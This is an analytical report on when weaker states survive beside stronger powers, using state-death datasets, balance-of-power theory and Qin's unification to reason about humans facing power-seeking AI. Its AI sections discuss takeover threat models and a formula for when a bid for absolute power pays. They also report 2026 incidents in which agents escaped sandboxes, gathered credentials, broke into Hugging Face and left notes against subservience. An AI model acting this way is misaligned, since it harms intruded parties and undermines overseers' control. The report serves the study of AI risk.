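# When weaker actors survive beside a stronger one that seeks power: the record of states and what it implies for humans and AI

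## What counts as survival, power-seeking and dominance

Some small states have lasted for centuries beside neighbours that could have conquered them, while others disappeared soon after a stronger power decided to take them. Historians and political scientists have proposed conditions that might explain the difference. Some writers on artificial intelligence now ask whether similar conditions could protect humans living alongside AI systems that seek power but cannot yet take control outright.

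In 416 BC Athens sent a fleet to Melos, a small Aegean island that had stayed out of the Athenian empire, and demanded its submission. The Melians refused, hoping for help from Sparta, which did not come. According to the historian Thucydides, the Athenians besieged the town, killed the adult men they captured, sold the women and children into slavery and settled the island themselves. San Marino, a republic of about 61 square kilometres on the Italian peninsula, traces its founding to AD 301. The Papal States surrounded it for more than two centuries, but it outlasted both them and Napoleon's empire, and it stayed independent when its neighbours merged into Italy. Melos and San Marino were both weaker actors, which in this report means parties that would probably lose an all-out fight with the strongest party around them.

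### Grades of survival

Most weaker actors end up somewhere between extermination, as at Melos, and full independence, as in San Marino. Extermination destroys the people along with the state, while annexation destroys the state but may leave the people much as they were. After Austria, Prussia and Russia finished dividing Poland in 1795, there were still millions of Poles but no Polish government. A client state survives in name, but a stronger party controls or vetoes its major decisions, as in Hungary after the Soviet invasion of 1956. An autonomous people runs its own domestic affairs and defers to the stronger party on foreign ones. Bhutan took this position in 1910, when it accepted British guidance in its external relations and Britain promised not to interfere in its internal administration. A fully independent state decides both domestic and foreign matters for itself, though it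 still has to take its neighbour's strength into account.

The political scientist Tanisha Fazal (2022), in *The Return of Conquest?*, sets a single threshold on this scale. She defines "state death" as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. Researchers can date and count such events, and by Fazal's count a state died every three years on average between 1816 and 1945. But the definition covers only formal loss of control. The Soviet Union put a friendlier government in Budapest and claimed no Hungarian territory, so Hungary formally kept its own foreign policy. Vietnam did much the same in Cambodia in 1978. The definition therefore excludes client states of this kind. It also excludes the loss of a province, such as Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014, if the rest of the state survives. Fazal does count the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq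 as violent state deaths, although the United States wanted neither country's land. Bhutan's arrangement of 1910 arguably comes close to qualifying too, though the Bhutanese governed themselves far more freely than the Hungarians did.

The definition also puts Melos and Poland in the same class, which matters a lot to anyone thinking about people rather than governments. Poland became a state again in 1918. Melos partly recovered too, because Sparta returned the surviving Melians to their island after beating Athens. Neither recovery would have been possible if the whole population had been killed.

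A formal test would work even worse for humans living beside AI systems, because humanity as a whole has no foreign policy to surrender. Humans would have client status if parliaments kept voting and courts kept sitting while AI systems decided every important question, but no treaty would record the change. They would be closer to autonomy if they governed their own communities while AI systems controlled most industry and all weapons. Whether either outcome counts as survival is partly a question of values, but both are very different from extinction.

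### Why an AI system might seek power

Power-seeking means trying to gain or keep resources, influence and freedom of action, either for their own sake or because they help achieve almost any goal. The usual argument about AI relies on the second reason. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps without a person directing each one. It cannot reach its goal if somebody switches it off, and it is more likely to reach most goals if it has more money, computing power and information. Philosophers use the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to want the same few means.

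*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) explains why those means might set an AI against people. Developers cannot simply write down an agent's goals, so they train it by rewarding behaviour or by having it imitate humans. It may pick up goals that conflict with what its developers or humanity want. An agent with such goals is misaligned, and if it also tries to keep itself running, it has a reason to stop humans from shutting it down.

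The main doubt is whether agents will pursue power just because it is useful. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money would help with nearly everything a person wants, yet most people would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things. Arguing that AI will disempower humanity requires showing that agents are likely to seek enough power to permanently strip humans of control, which is a far stronger claim than that power is useful. On this view, some misalignment is to be expected and proves little, since even a system that slightly overvalues humans drinking green tea is misaligned. The argument depends on systems that care drastically too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that it outweighs everything. Thorstad reports asking GPT-4o, by then an old model,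 whether it would give every living person tumours to cure cancer as fast as possible. It refused and gave the ordinary moral reasons.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asks more formally how much an observer can predict without knowing anything about an agent's goals. The agent faces a decision tree, a branching diagram of choices and chance events with a finite number of possible outcomes. Each strategy yields a lottery, a set of probabilities over those outcomes, and an agent has more power where it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. Tarsney represents ignorance about goals by randomly drawing the agent's utility function, which scores every outcome between 0 and 1. No outcome is more likely than another to score highly, any pattern of scores is possible, and the outcomes almost never all score the same. The agent then maximises its expected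 score.

Two results support the convergence argument. If one branch offers every lottery that another does and some extra ones, a random agent is more likely to take the first branch. If the extra lotteries widen the choice in every direction, as more money or computing power roughly would, the agent takes that branch with probability 1. With a little idealisation, survival and free information both count as gains in power under these definitions.

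Most real choices are messier, because gaining some options means losing others. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. On branch A, the agent may rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. On branch B, it may make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others, giving that outcome a probability of 3/12 and the rest 1/12 each. An agent content with everything except a single bad outcome expects a score of 1 from A and 11/12 from B. An agent that cares only for a single good outcome expects 1/9 from A and 3/12 from B. The first agent chooses A and the second chooses B, so no fact about which branch holds "more power" would tell an observer what a random agent will do. Tarsney uses a case of this form to prove that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict random agents' choices, even as a tendency.

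The difficulty fades near the top. Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, and no agent of this kind can expect to do better from any other position, whatever it wants. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. The size of the gamble an agent would accept follows from the same assumptions. Let its best outcome score 1, let *v* be what it expects if it leaves things as they are, and let *f* be what it expects after a failed bid for absolute power. If the bid fails with probability *p*, making it pays when

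(1 − *p*) + *pf* > *v*, or equivalently *p* < (1 − *v*)/(1 − *f*).

For an agent that regards defeat as the worst possible outcome, *f* is 0. Such an agent will accept up to a 70 per cent chance of failure if it expects 0.3 from the existing arrangement, but only up to 10 per cent if it expects 0.9.

An agent without a good chance of absolute power faces a high *p*, and usually has less to gain as well. Tarsney concludes that in a world of many powers, where even the strongest cannot hope for near-total control and trying to get it is dangerous, instrumental convergence may be of relatively little help in predicting what agents will do. This conclusion shifts attention from the agent's nature to its circumstances: how likely a bid for power is to fail, the penalty for failing, and how well the agent does without trying. It does not predict that agents will behave well. Other actors can influence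 all of these circumstances, so the history of states might be informative.

An agent that expects near-absolute power within a few years is in a different position from one that never expects it, even if the two are equally weak today and behave identically. Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI weaker than humans would have reason to hide its aims, and that any bargain with it would probably last only until it could take over. Tarsney's weaker prediction covers only an agent that never expects near-absolute power.

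Developers' own reports from 2026 describe conduct that resembles power-seeking, much of it in tests with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the fullest account. Agents that were supposed to work offline and alone found routes to the internet, exchanged messages through a shared software store, collected credentials and administrator rights, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were mainly looking for answers to test problems, some of which may have had no solution. But some agents set aside their own tasks to gather access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group, which is very close to what the convergence argument describes. Others called the activity unethical and withdrew. Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026) summarises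 a separate OpenAI disclosure about a model in training that, on 27 occasions, left notes for its future work telling itself not to be subservient to humans. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models entered outside systems without authorisation; a search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test by the British government's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

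These records weaken one part of Thorstad's case. GPT-4o's answer about tumours showed that a model can state the right moral reasons in conversation. One agent in the Hugging Face incident did so too, writing that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Then another agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent carried on. Thorstad's point about degree holds up better, because the records show modest power-seeking, while catastrophic power-seeking remains an inference. None of these agents tried to take control of humanity, and OpenAI found in later tests that the propensity to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of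 catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", which seems about the right revision for this evidence.

### Dominance and the range below it

Dominance is a position from which one actor can impose its will on all others combined, with little loss to itself and for as long as it likes. An actor without dominance may still be able to do great harm or win many contests. Writers on AI use a similar term, "decisive strategic advantage". *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) borrows a definition on which the holder can secure the outcomes it prefers across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely. The paper applies the term to the United States acquiring powerful AI before its rivals, but the definition fits an AI system equally well.

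Patell and Guest doubt that a state with nuclear-armed rivals can attain such an advantage. It would have to meet several demanding technical conditions at once to reduce the expected damage from retaliation below a disastrous level. Their test is useful because it distinguishes the power to destroy from the power to dominate. The Soviet Union of 1980 could have killed most people in western Europe, but it could not dictate policy to France. Similarly, an AI system able to release a lethal pathogen would not be dominant if it still needed people to run the power stations and repair the machines it depended on.

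In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein identifies the range of AI power within which it makes sense to reason about AI as strategists reason about states. Systems much weaker than humans pose little risk even if their goals conflict with human ones. Strategic models don't apply to systems vastly stronger than humans, just as they don't apply to a person stepping on an ant-hill, because the stronger side loses almost nothing in the conflict. In the wide "middle" between these limits, AI systems could carry out cyberattacks, biological attacks or drone strikes but would still have to weigh how humans might respond.

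The limits of that range are unclear. Bengio and colleagues observe that AI systems may be superhuman at some tasks and poor at others, so there may be no single moment at which they overtake people. It is also unclear whose strength to measure. Goldstein, who thinks war between AI and humanity is relatively likely, allows the AI side to be one system, a swarm of identical agents or a government of different ones. In a small-scale example, the Hugging Face agents shared discoveries across separate test runs and achieved more than any of them was likely to achieve alone. The relevant actor is whatever group can act together, and its size can change quickly.

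Goldstein's upper limit and Tarsney's result together create a problem for humans. Rivals and the losses it would suffer in a fight can restrain an AI system in the middle range, where the argument that it will seek power is least predictive. The argument is most predictive when the system is close to dominance, and by then those restraints have lost much of their force. If humans are to be protected as some weaker states have been, either AI systems must stay in the middle range or the protection must come from something other than the balance of strength.

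Bargains can fail even within the middle range because of what political scientists call a commitment problem. A deal would benefit both sides, but one of them will later have reason to break it and cannot credibly promise not to. For example, a state whose army is growing fast may sincerely offer its neighbour peace, but the neighbour may fight anyway because nothing will hold that state to its offer once its army has grown.

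## How often weaker states have disappeared

Fazal's rate of one state death every three years before 1945 is hard to judge without knowing how many states there were, and scholars' counts differ almost tenfold. For 1820, the list political scientists use most often has 23 states, all in Europe and the Americas, while a newer list has about 219. Asian Review of Books' review of *Before Colonization*, a 2025 book about the states missing from the older list, gives both figures.

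### Fazal's list of states

The shorter list comes from the Correlates of War project, which compiles data on wars and the states that fight them. For the years before 1920, a state qualifies only if it had at least 500,000 people and hosted diplomatic missions from both Britain and France. In later years, a state can qualify by belonging to the League of Nations or the United Nations. Fazal (2004) used this list in *State Death in the International System*, the first systematic study of how often states die and why.

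A state could die by conquest, prolonged occupation, joining a federation or breaking up. Knowt's *State Death in the International System*, a set of anonymous study notes on the article, lists 50 deaths, 35 of them violent, among 202 states. The notes are a weak source and give two different end dates for the data (1992 and 2003), but their totals fit a rate of roughly one death every three years.

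Fifty out of 202 is a quarter, but this understates the danger to a nineteenth-century state, because the 202 include dozens of countries that became independent after 1945 and have existed only during the safest period on record. About half the countries on a map of 1816 no longer exist, as Fazal points out in *State Death* (2007).

For that book, Fazal also changed the criteria for including a state on the list. Critics had called the Correlates of War list Eurocentric because it depended on British and French diplomatic missions. In *State Membership in the International System*, Fazal describes searching archives in both countries for treaties of alliance, commerce or navigation, and accepting such a treaty in place of a mission. Fazal kept the population threshold. The change added a number of states and gave many others earlier starting dates. In the 2022 essay, Fazal says about a quarter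 of states died violently between 1816 and 1945, while the totals in the study notes work out at 17 per cent. Some of the gap probably comes from the added states, and some from leaving out countries that did not exist until after 1945.

About half of the states that have died violently since 1816 later came back, and Fazal identifies nationalist resistance to the conqueror as an important predictor of which ones did. Korea, Cambodia and Fiji all returned after colonial rule. Czechoslovakia, founded in 1918, disappeared in 1939, returned after the Second World War and dissolved itself in 1992. Fiji was a British colony from 1874 to 1970, so nobody who had governed the old state lived to see the new one. Resistance was rarely enough by itself. Korea came back because Japan lost a world war to other powers, and Fiji because Britain was giving up its empire.

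### Turning deaths into risks

A simple percentage treats a state that died after ten years like one that died after a hundred. It also doesn't show how long a surviving state will last. Event history analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, addresses both problems by measuring risk year by year. For each year a state existed, the researcher records whether it died, along with traits such as how powerful it was, whether it had an ally, and whether it lay between two rivals. A state still alive when the data end counts as having survived until then, with no assumption about its future.

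The probability that a state dies in a given year, if it has survived that far, is roughly what statisticians call its hazard. According to the Knowt notes, Fazal used the Cox proportional hazards model, in which

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(*b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …).

Here *h*₀(*t*) is a baseline hazard that all states share, each *x* is a characteristic of the state, and each *b* measures how much that characteristic matters. To estimate the *b*s, researchers compare each state that died with all the states that could have died at the same point but survived. They usually report the results as hazard ratios. A ratio of 1 means a characteristic makes no difference, and a ratio of 2 means it doubles the risk in any year.

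After 1945, a state's hazard of violent death was about 94 per cent lower than before (a hazard ratio of about 0.06), and scholars still dispute why. States lying between rivals faced about 2.4 times the hazard of other states. Fazal could not distinguish the effect of either power or alliances from zero. Fazal calls the relationship between power and survival "tenuous", which is a better description than "absent" because, with only 35 violent deaths in the data, a moderate effect of power could easily go undetected.

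### Why power predicts so little

The weak link between power and survival is surprising because weak states are easier to conquer. It is also hard to reconcile with neorealism, the school of thought that explains how states behave by the lack of any authority above them. Neorealists expect states that neglect their armies and alliances to disappear over time, leaving mostly prudent ones. If power and alliances have little to do with which states die, it is hard to see how this would happen.

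One possible explanation is that the study measured the wrong kind of power. Fazal used the Correlates of War index of national capability, which combines a state's shares of the world's soldiers, military spending, iron and steel output, energy use and population. The index doesn't account for the strength of a state's neighbours. Poland in 1939 lay between Germany and the Soviet Union, yet an index of global shares would rank it as safer than Switzerland because it had far more people and a much larger share of the world's military resources.

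Weak states may also make up for their weakness. Lemke (2019), in *State-Making Lessons for International Relations Research*, argues that since so many small states have survived without being able to conquer anyone, they must have used other means, such as diplomacy, alliances, economic growth and a strong national identity. Drivers with poor eyesight might likewise have few accidents because they seldom drive at night, even though poor eyesight makes driving more dangerous. If weak states compensate in a similar way, weakness could be dangerous in itself and still show little relation to state death in the data.

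Lemke argues more generally that studies of state death pay too little attention to each state's earlier history. Fazal's analyses don't account for whether a state was at war, whether it won, or how it began. A state that fights its way to independence may start with an experienced army and a loyal population, and both could affect its later power and its chances of survival. Lemke warns that well-known findings about war, state failure and state death may be spurious for this reason. Omitting a cause can also hide a real relationship, so the warning applies to the failure to find an effect of power too.

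The remaining possibility is that the weakest states never got onto the list. The rule about diplomatic missions makes this a serious worry. Fazal found that African and Asian states with commercial treaties but no embassies were more likely to die than states in Latin America and the Middle East that hosted consulates and embassies from the colonial powers. Britain signed treaties with Sindh, Nagpur and Punjab but never opened missions there, and it later took over all three. A list that requires missions therefore tends to leave out the states that the great powers considered acceptable to conquer.

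The same rules also leave out some survivors, such as San Marino, which has never had close to 500,000 people, and nineteenth-century Bhutan, which hosted no British or French embassy. A fuller list could therefore make weak states look either more or less endangered.

### The states missing from the older list

Griffiths and Butcher (2013), in *Introducing the International System(s) Dataset (ISD), 1816–2011*, set out to build that fuller list. They objected to the mission requirement and to a size rule that disqualified many mid-sized states before 1920, so that whole regional systems of states were missing. Their criteria produced 363 states, 100 of them new to the data. Butcher and Griffiths (2020), in *Codebook International System(s) Dataset (ISD), Version 2*, lowered the population threshold from 100,000 to 10,000. A state also needs autonomy over a specific population, and its sovereignty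 must be either uncontested or acknowledged by the relevant international actors. The second version lists 482 states between 1816 and 2016.

State death looks far more common on this list than in Fazal's 2004 article. About 195 independent states exist today, so roughly 287 of the 482, or six in ten, must have ended. Over two centuries, that is about one every eight months. The totals for Fazal's article show a quarter of states dying, or one every three and a half years.

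The 120 states that Butcher and Griffiths added in the second version are especially informative, because most of them were presumably small. The codebook gives an end date for every one, the latest being 1944 for the Sultanate of Aussa, in what is now Ethiopia. Fifty-six of the 120 ended between 1881 and 1911, while European empires divided up Africa and the Dutch completed their conquest of the East Indies. The political scientist J. C. Sharman refers to a "mass extinction of non-Western polities" in his praise for Butcher and Griffiths's *Before Colonization*.

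A record of 120 endings out of 120 somewhat overstates the danger. A state that started small, survived and grew past 100,000 people would probably have been in the first version already, so the second version would have added those that never grew that large. Some states are also counted more than once. Gianyar, a kingdom on Bali, appears three times because it lost and regained its independence twice.

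Not all the endings were conquests. Nine of the 120 are small German states that ended on the same day, 18 August 1866, when they signed an alliance with Prussia that led to the North German Confederation. Butcher and Griffiths have a category for voluntary unification, but it is hard to say how voluntary this one was. Prussia had just defeated Austria and was about to annex Frankfurt. The people of these states mostly kept their lives and their local governments, and in that respect were much better off than the people of Melos.

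Some of the dates are also less exact than they look. Asian Review of Books describes Butcher and Griffiths's distinction between "billiard ball" states, which are centralised and have clear borders, and "bull's-eye" states, in which the ruler's authority fades with distance from the centre and may overlap with a neighbour's. Most nineteenth-century states outside Europe and East Asia were bull's-eye states. A ruler on the outskirts of one might pay tribute to two courts and obey neither fully. Such a state could lose its independence over decades, so choosing a single year for its end takes considerable judgement. For example, the two versions of the dataset date the end of Fouta Djallon, in West Africa, nine years apart.

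Even with these corrections, the longer list makes it hard to believe that the powerful generally spared the weak. It does suggest why differences in power might matter so little. Punjab had a large, modern army that fought Britain in two hard wars, and it lost its independence in 1849. The small kingdoms of Bali had no comparable army and also lost their independence. Once a state was far weaker than an empire that wanted its territory, being somewhat stronger than other victims delayed its conquest by a few years at most. A statistical comparison of Punjab with Bali would show little benefit from power, although the gap between each of them and its conqueror was decisive.

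### Governments that nobody recognised

Lemke and Crabtree (2019), in *Territorial Contenders*, extend the search to organisations that govern people and territory without general diplomatic recognition, which they call territorial contenders. These include rebel governments, warlords, breakaway regions, and the Islamic State when it ruled parts of Iraq and Syria. The data cover 187 contenders inside the borders of 62 sovereign states and record when each gained and lost its territory, how many people and troops it had, whom it fought and whether a foreign state supported it.

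The average contender governed 1.5 million people, three times the Correlates of War threshold, and had access to about 9,000 troops. The older lists left these contenders out because they lacked recognition. About 80 per cent of them experienced conflict, and many ended when the state whose territory they had taken defeated them militarily.

The contenders lasted only a little over ten years on average, judging by the dataset's 1,942 observations, one for each year of each contender's life. The true average must be somewhat longer, because some contenders still held territory when the data ended. Somaliland, for example, has governed itself since 1991.

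Lemke (2025), in *How States Die*, analyses sovereign states and territorial contenders together and still finds that a state's strength is unrelated to its death. If weakness made states more likely to die, adding so many fragile governments to the data should have revealed it. This is the best evidence against the idea that Fazal's result merely reflects which states were counted. The finding is also hard to reconcile with Lemke's earlier view that unrecognised governments have worse prospects because they have less capacity and less legitimacy. If lower capacity made them less likely to survive, strength should help predict which of them die. Perhaps legitimacy matters more than capacity, or perhaps recognition itself offers some protection.

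Despite its broader title, the book covers only the developing world, as Lemke's chapter *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025) makes clear. That leaves out most of the strongest states of the past two centuries, and an effect of strength is hard to detect in a sample with few strong members. Lemke's result is therefore evidence against power mattering a great deal among weak and middling states, but it has little bearing on whether being a great power helps a state survive.

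Lemke finds that victory in conflict is not associated with longer survival. Kristian Skrede Gleditsch, who studies conflict at the University of Essex, reports in a note on the book that defeat does raise the risk of state death. Both findings can hold because losing a war can end a state at once, while winning may only postpone the next war.

Gleditsch also questions what Lemke counts as death. For Lemke, a state dies when its core governing institutions no longer control any territory or people, which can happen through revolution. By this definition, one Cuban state died in the late 1950s and another replaced it. Somalia died in 1991, though no other state took it over. Gleditsch thinks it may be reasonable to count cases in which a contender replaces a government, but asks why a change of regime by a group that held no territory should be treated differently. The answer depends on what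 one wants to know. Somalis suffered terribly when their state collapsed, and a definition that requires a foreign conqueror would exclude that collapse. But most Cubans went on living in Cuba, so a forecast about whether a people will survive should not count the 1959 revolution as a failure to survive.

### Applying the rates to a new case

The estimated chance that a weaker actor will disappear within twenty years depends on the period and type of actor used to calculate it. Fazal estimates that there were about a third as many states before 1945 as there are now, so perhaps 65. One death every three years among 65 states is an annual risk of about 0.5 per cent, or 10 per cent over twenty years. Applying the hazard ratio for the period after 1945 lowers the twenty-year risk to below 1 per cent. If every territorial contender had died at the end of its recorded years, their annual risk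 would be almost 10 per cent and their twenty-year risk close to 90 per cent.

All three figures describe weaker actors living near stronger ones, so there is no single base rate to look up. The rate depends mostly on which list one chooses, and that choice rests on a judgement about which past cases the new one resembles. The figures still count against both the claim that the strong always destroy the weak and the claim that conquest is a rare accident.

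Average rates also hide the way state deaths cluster. Nine German states disappeared in a single day and dozens of African ones within a generation, a pattern that an annual risk of 0.5 per cent does not show. When a single change endangers many weaker actors at once, an average taken over quieter decades gives little warning. This matters for humans living beside AI systems, since a change in what those systems can do could affect everyone at the same time. There is also only one humanity, so a one-in-ten risk of its death would be alarming, even though an insurer with a hundred policies might find that rate reassuring.

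By 1880 the kingdom of Benin, in what is now southern Nigeria, had existed for centuries and had traded with Europeans for most of that time without losing its independence. An estimate based on that history alone would have put its annual risk of losing it close to zero. British troops captured its capital in February 1897. A forecaster in 1880 would have needed to know how Europe's ability to take African territory, and its reasons for wanting to, had changed.

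## What keeps a rising power short of dominance

Britain was far from dominant when its troops captured Benin's capital in 1897. France, Germany or Russia could have given it a long and expensive war, but none of them had a reason to fight one over Benin. Rivals may therefore keep a strong power from dominance without saving every weaker state. Weaker actors still have better prospects while those rivals exist, because they may find an ally or resist hard enough that the strong power prefers a deal. Neither option is much use against a party that can easily defeat everyone else at once.

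### How coalitions form and fail

The best-known account of what stops a rising power is balance-of-power theory. In Kenneth Waltz's neorealist version, each state wants to survive and has to look after itself. A state strong enough to conquer all the others threatens them whatever its leaders currently intend, because intentions can change. The theory therefore expects the others to build up their own arms or ally with one another, both of which political scientists call balancing. They do this to protect themselves, and need not care about justice or the weak. A would-be conqueror that foresees this may not try, and if it does, the coalition should beat it. Expansion also tends to get harder as armies move farther from home and have more conquered people to hold down.

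Coalitions are hard to assemble, though, because each member would like the others to do the fighting. Suppose that six states would each lose 10 units of whatever they value if a seventh became dominant. Resisting costs a state 3 units and lowers the chance of that outcome by 15 percentage points. Whatever the others do, a state that resists gains 1.5 units on average for its 3, so it stays at home. If all six resisted, the chance would fall by 90 points and each would gain 9 units for its 3. More generally, let *n* states each face a loss *L*, and let resistance cost each of them *c* and lower the risk by *r*. Every state then has a reason to free-ride on a coalition that would benefit them all whenever

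*rL* < *c* < *nrL*.

A rising power can also divide its opponents. It may offer one a separate peace or part of another's territory, and it benefits from any doubt about which state is the most dangerous. Other states may join the likely winner because they are too weak to resist or want a share of the spoils, a choice political scientists call bandwagoning. Each state that joins strengthens the rising power and makes resistance less promising for the rest, so a coalition can collapse quickly.

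### The record outside Europe

Scholars long tested balance of power theory almost entirely on modern Europe, where the theory originated. Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, tested it on eight cases from outside modern Europe, studied by nine scholars. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth 2007) sets out the cases and definitions at greater length. The cases run from the Assyrian empire in the Middle East between 900 and 600 BC to East Asia between 1300 and 1900. Others cover the Greek cities facing Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, China before 221 BC, and the Americas from 1400 to 1800.

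"Balance of power" has meant many things, so the definitions matter here. Kaufman and colleagues treat a group of states as a system when each has to take the others' behaviour into account. Any autonomous actor counts as a member, especially one that controlled an army, so tribes can qualify as well as kingdoms. One state has hegemony over another if it effectively controls the other's foreign policy. They call a system a hierarchy if one power dominates most of it politically and militarily. They count an alliance as balancing only if its members aim to check the power that might come to dominate the whole system. A state that sides with that power against a neighbour it fears is bandwagoning.

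Kaufman and colleagues report that their cases ended in hegemony "over and over again". That alone would refute balance-of-power theory, but they also asked whether states had tried to balance and been overwhelmed for other reasons. The evidence for such attempts is also weak. For example, the Greek kingdoms that succeeded Alexander's empire failed to combine effectively against Rome. Wohlforth and colleagues conclude that hegemony becomes likely when the leading power can both govern its conquests well enough to draw strength from them and face no major new powers entering the system from outside.

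Eight counterexamples are enough to refute Waltz's claim that hegemony has led to balance "through all of the centuries we can contemplate". They are much less useful for estimating how often a rising power will succeed, because they are not a random sample. Hegemony in this sense can also be fairly mild. Korea accepted the overlordship of China's Ming dynasty but kept its own kings, and so fared far better than Melos.

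*Lost in transition* (Lebow and Valentino, 2009) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It finds that the European system and the global one that grew out of it have almost never been hegemonic, since no state could order either system at the other major powers' expense for long. Both findings can be right, because they mostly concern different places and *Lost in transition* defines hegemony more strictly. Together they suggest that Europe's experience is one possible outcome and a poor guide to the rest of history.

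Daniel Nexon, a political scientist who reviewed four books on balance-of-power theory, concluded in *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (Duck of Minerva, 2009) that the evidence contradicts the stronger versions of the theory. A weak version might fit the evidence if it separates the pressures on states from the prediction that a balance will result. In that version, a rising power gives other states a reason to resist, but they may resist too late or not at all.

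### Qin and its six rivals

Ancient China is an especially difficult case for balance-of-power theory because balancing worked there for three centuries before it failed. Victoria Hui, in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004), dates the system from 656 BC, when the state of Qi led an alliance that checked Chu, its powerful southern rival. Several other states later sought dominance, and all failed. Wu captured Chu's capital in 506 BC, overreached, and fell to its own neighbour Yue in 473 BC. Wei attacked two neighbours in the fourth century BC and lost decisively both times when Qi intervened.

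Qin, on the western edge, was then one of the weaker great powers and had recently lost valuable territory to Wei. From 356 BC its rulers adopted reforms that other states had tried, but took them much further. They removed the nobility from the administration and extended the court's authority through counties and villages to individual households. They gave land to every registered man, taxed almost everything above subsistence and introduced universal conscription. Over the previous three centuries, Qin had started 11 of the 161 wars involving great powers. Between 356 and 221 BC it started 51 of 95 and won 47 of those 51.

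Qin's rivals responded to its 51 attacks with only eight alliances, and Qin defeated or broke up five of them. The six rival states were often busy attacking one another, in 27 of the 95 wars. Zhao built a formidable cavalry and used it to conquer a smaller neighbour. In 279 BC, Zhao agreed to peace with Qin, which wanted its rear secure for an invasion of Chu. Zhao fought Qin only after Qin attacked it in 262 BC.

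Qin also worked to divide its opponents. In 312 BC its king offered Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* is about half a kilometre) to abandon an alliance with Qi. Chu accepted, but Qin handed over only six *li*. In 247 BC an alliance under a general from Wei drove Qin's army back to the Yellow River. Qin bribed officials at the Wei court to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. Wei's king dismissed him, and the alliance broke up.

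Even successful balancing helped Qin. For decades Qi looked at least as dangerous as Qin, and in 284 BC a coalition that Qin had encouraged crushed it. This removed one of the few states that could have led resistance, and Qin became unmistakably the main threat only afterwards. By then most of its rivals were too damaged to copy its reforms. Qin kept them weak by killing captured soldiers in large numbers, and Han and Wei became so demoralised that they gave up land without fighting. By 257 BC Qin held about half the territory in the system. Hui thinks the outcome was still open until the alliance of 247 BC collapsed. Qin began its final campaigns in 236 BC, conquered Han in 230 BC, and took Qi, the last of its six rivals, in 221 BC.

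### Why Europe took a different path

Hui explains the contrast with Europe mainly by how rulers raised money and troops. Qin built an administration that could tax and conscript its own people. France and the Habsburgs, the leading contenders in sixteenth-century Europe, hired mercenaries, borrowed at ruinous rates and sold public offices. These methods produced armies quickly but left both powers close to bankruptcy and unable to hold what they won. European rulers were also less ruthless towards one another than Qin had been, partly because they might need a defeated enemy as an ally in the next war.

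Revolutionary France replaced most of the old methods with universal conscription, direct rule and promotion by merit, and under Napoleon it came close to conquering the continent. But it still depended on allies, who supplied about half of the 600,000 troops that invaded Russia in 1812 and who could change sides. Qin had raised 600,000 troops against Chu from its own population, although France may have had more people than all the Warring States combined. Britain, meanwhile, had developed a system of public borrowing that let it outspend France and lure away France's allies.

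A rival explanation is that Europe was harder to conquer. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera points to its mountain ranges and surrounding seas. Hui replies that China had mountains and great rivers too, which is a fair answer about mountains but a weaker one about the sea. Napoleon could not reach London by land, as Qin could reach every rival's capital. Kaufman and colleagues also cite the historian Ludwig Dehio's argument that Europe's balance survived because new powers kept joining from its edges, first Russia and later the United States. But newcomers do not always preserve a balance, since Qin came from the edge of the Chinese system and conquered the rest of it.

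Hui's account works best for the period before 1789, when France and the Habsburgs struggled to absorb even neighbours they could reach by land. Geography better explains Napoleon's failure, because by then France had many of Qin's strengths. Robert Gilpin, a theorist of great-power decline, attributed Qin's success to a shift in military technology that favoured attack, but Hui finds it hard to believe that ancient hand weapons favoured the attacker while early modern artillery favoured the defender.

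### Growth that feeds on itself

Qin used nearby conquests as bases for more distant ones, so each success made the next one easier. *War Did Make States* (2023), by Lars-Erik Cederman and colleagues, found a similar pattern in Europe. Between 1490 and 1790, a state's growth through war strongly predicted its further growth, because new territory gave it more power to expand.

Yet Europe still had several great powers in 1790, because several states were growing in this way at the same time, often at the expense of smaller ones. Compounding leads to dominance only if one actor pulls away from all the others. If a leader's capability doubles every *a* months and a rival's every *b* months, and they start level, the leader's advantage after *t* months is

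2^(*t*/*a* − *t*/*b*).

If two rivals start level and one doubles its capability every six months while the other takes nine, the faster one is four times as capable as the other after three years and sixteen times after six. If both double at the same rate, they stay level, however fast that rate is.

AI systems would probably build on their gains faster than states have. Qin had to install officials and tax collectors before a conquered district added much to its strength, and its armies became less effective farther from home. An AI system that gained control of a distant data centre could start running copies of itself there almost at once. Absorbing conquests, one of the conditions that Wohlforth and colleagues identified, would be unusually easy.

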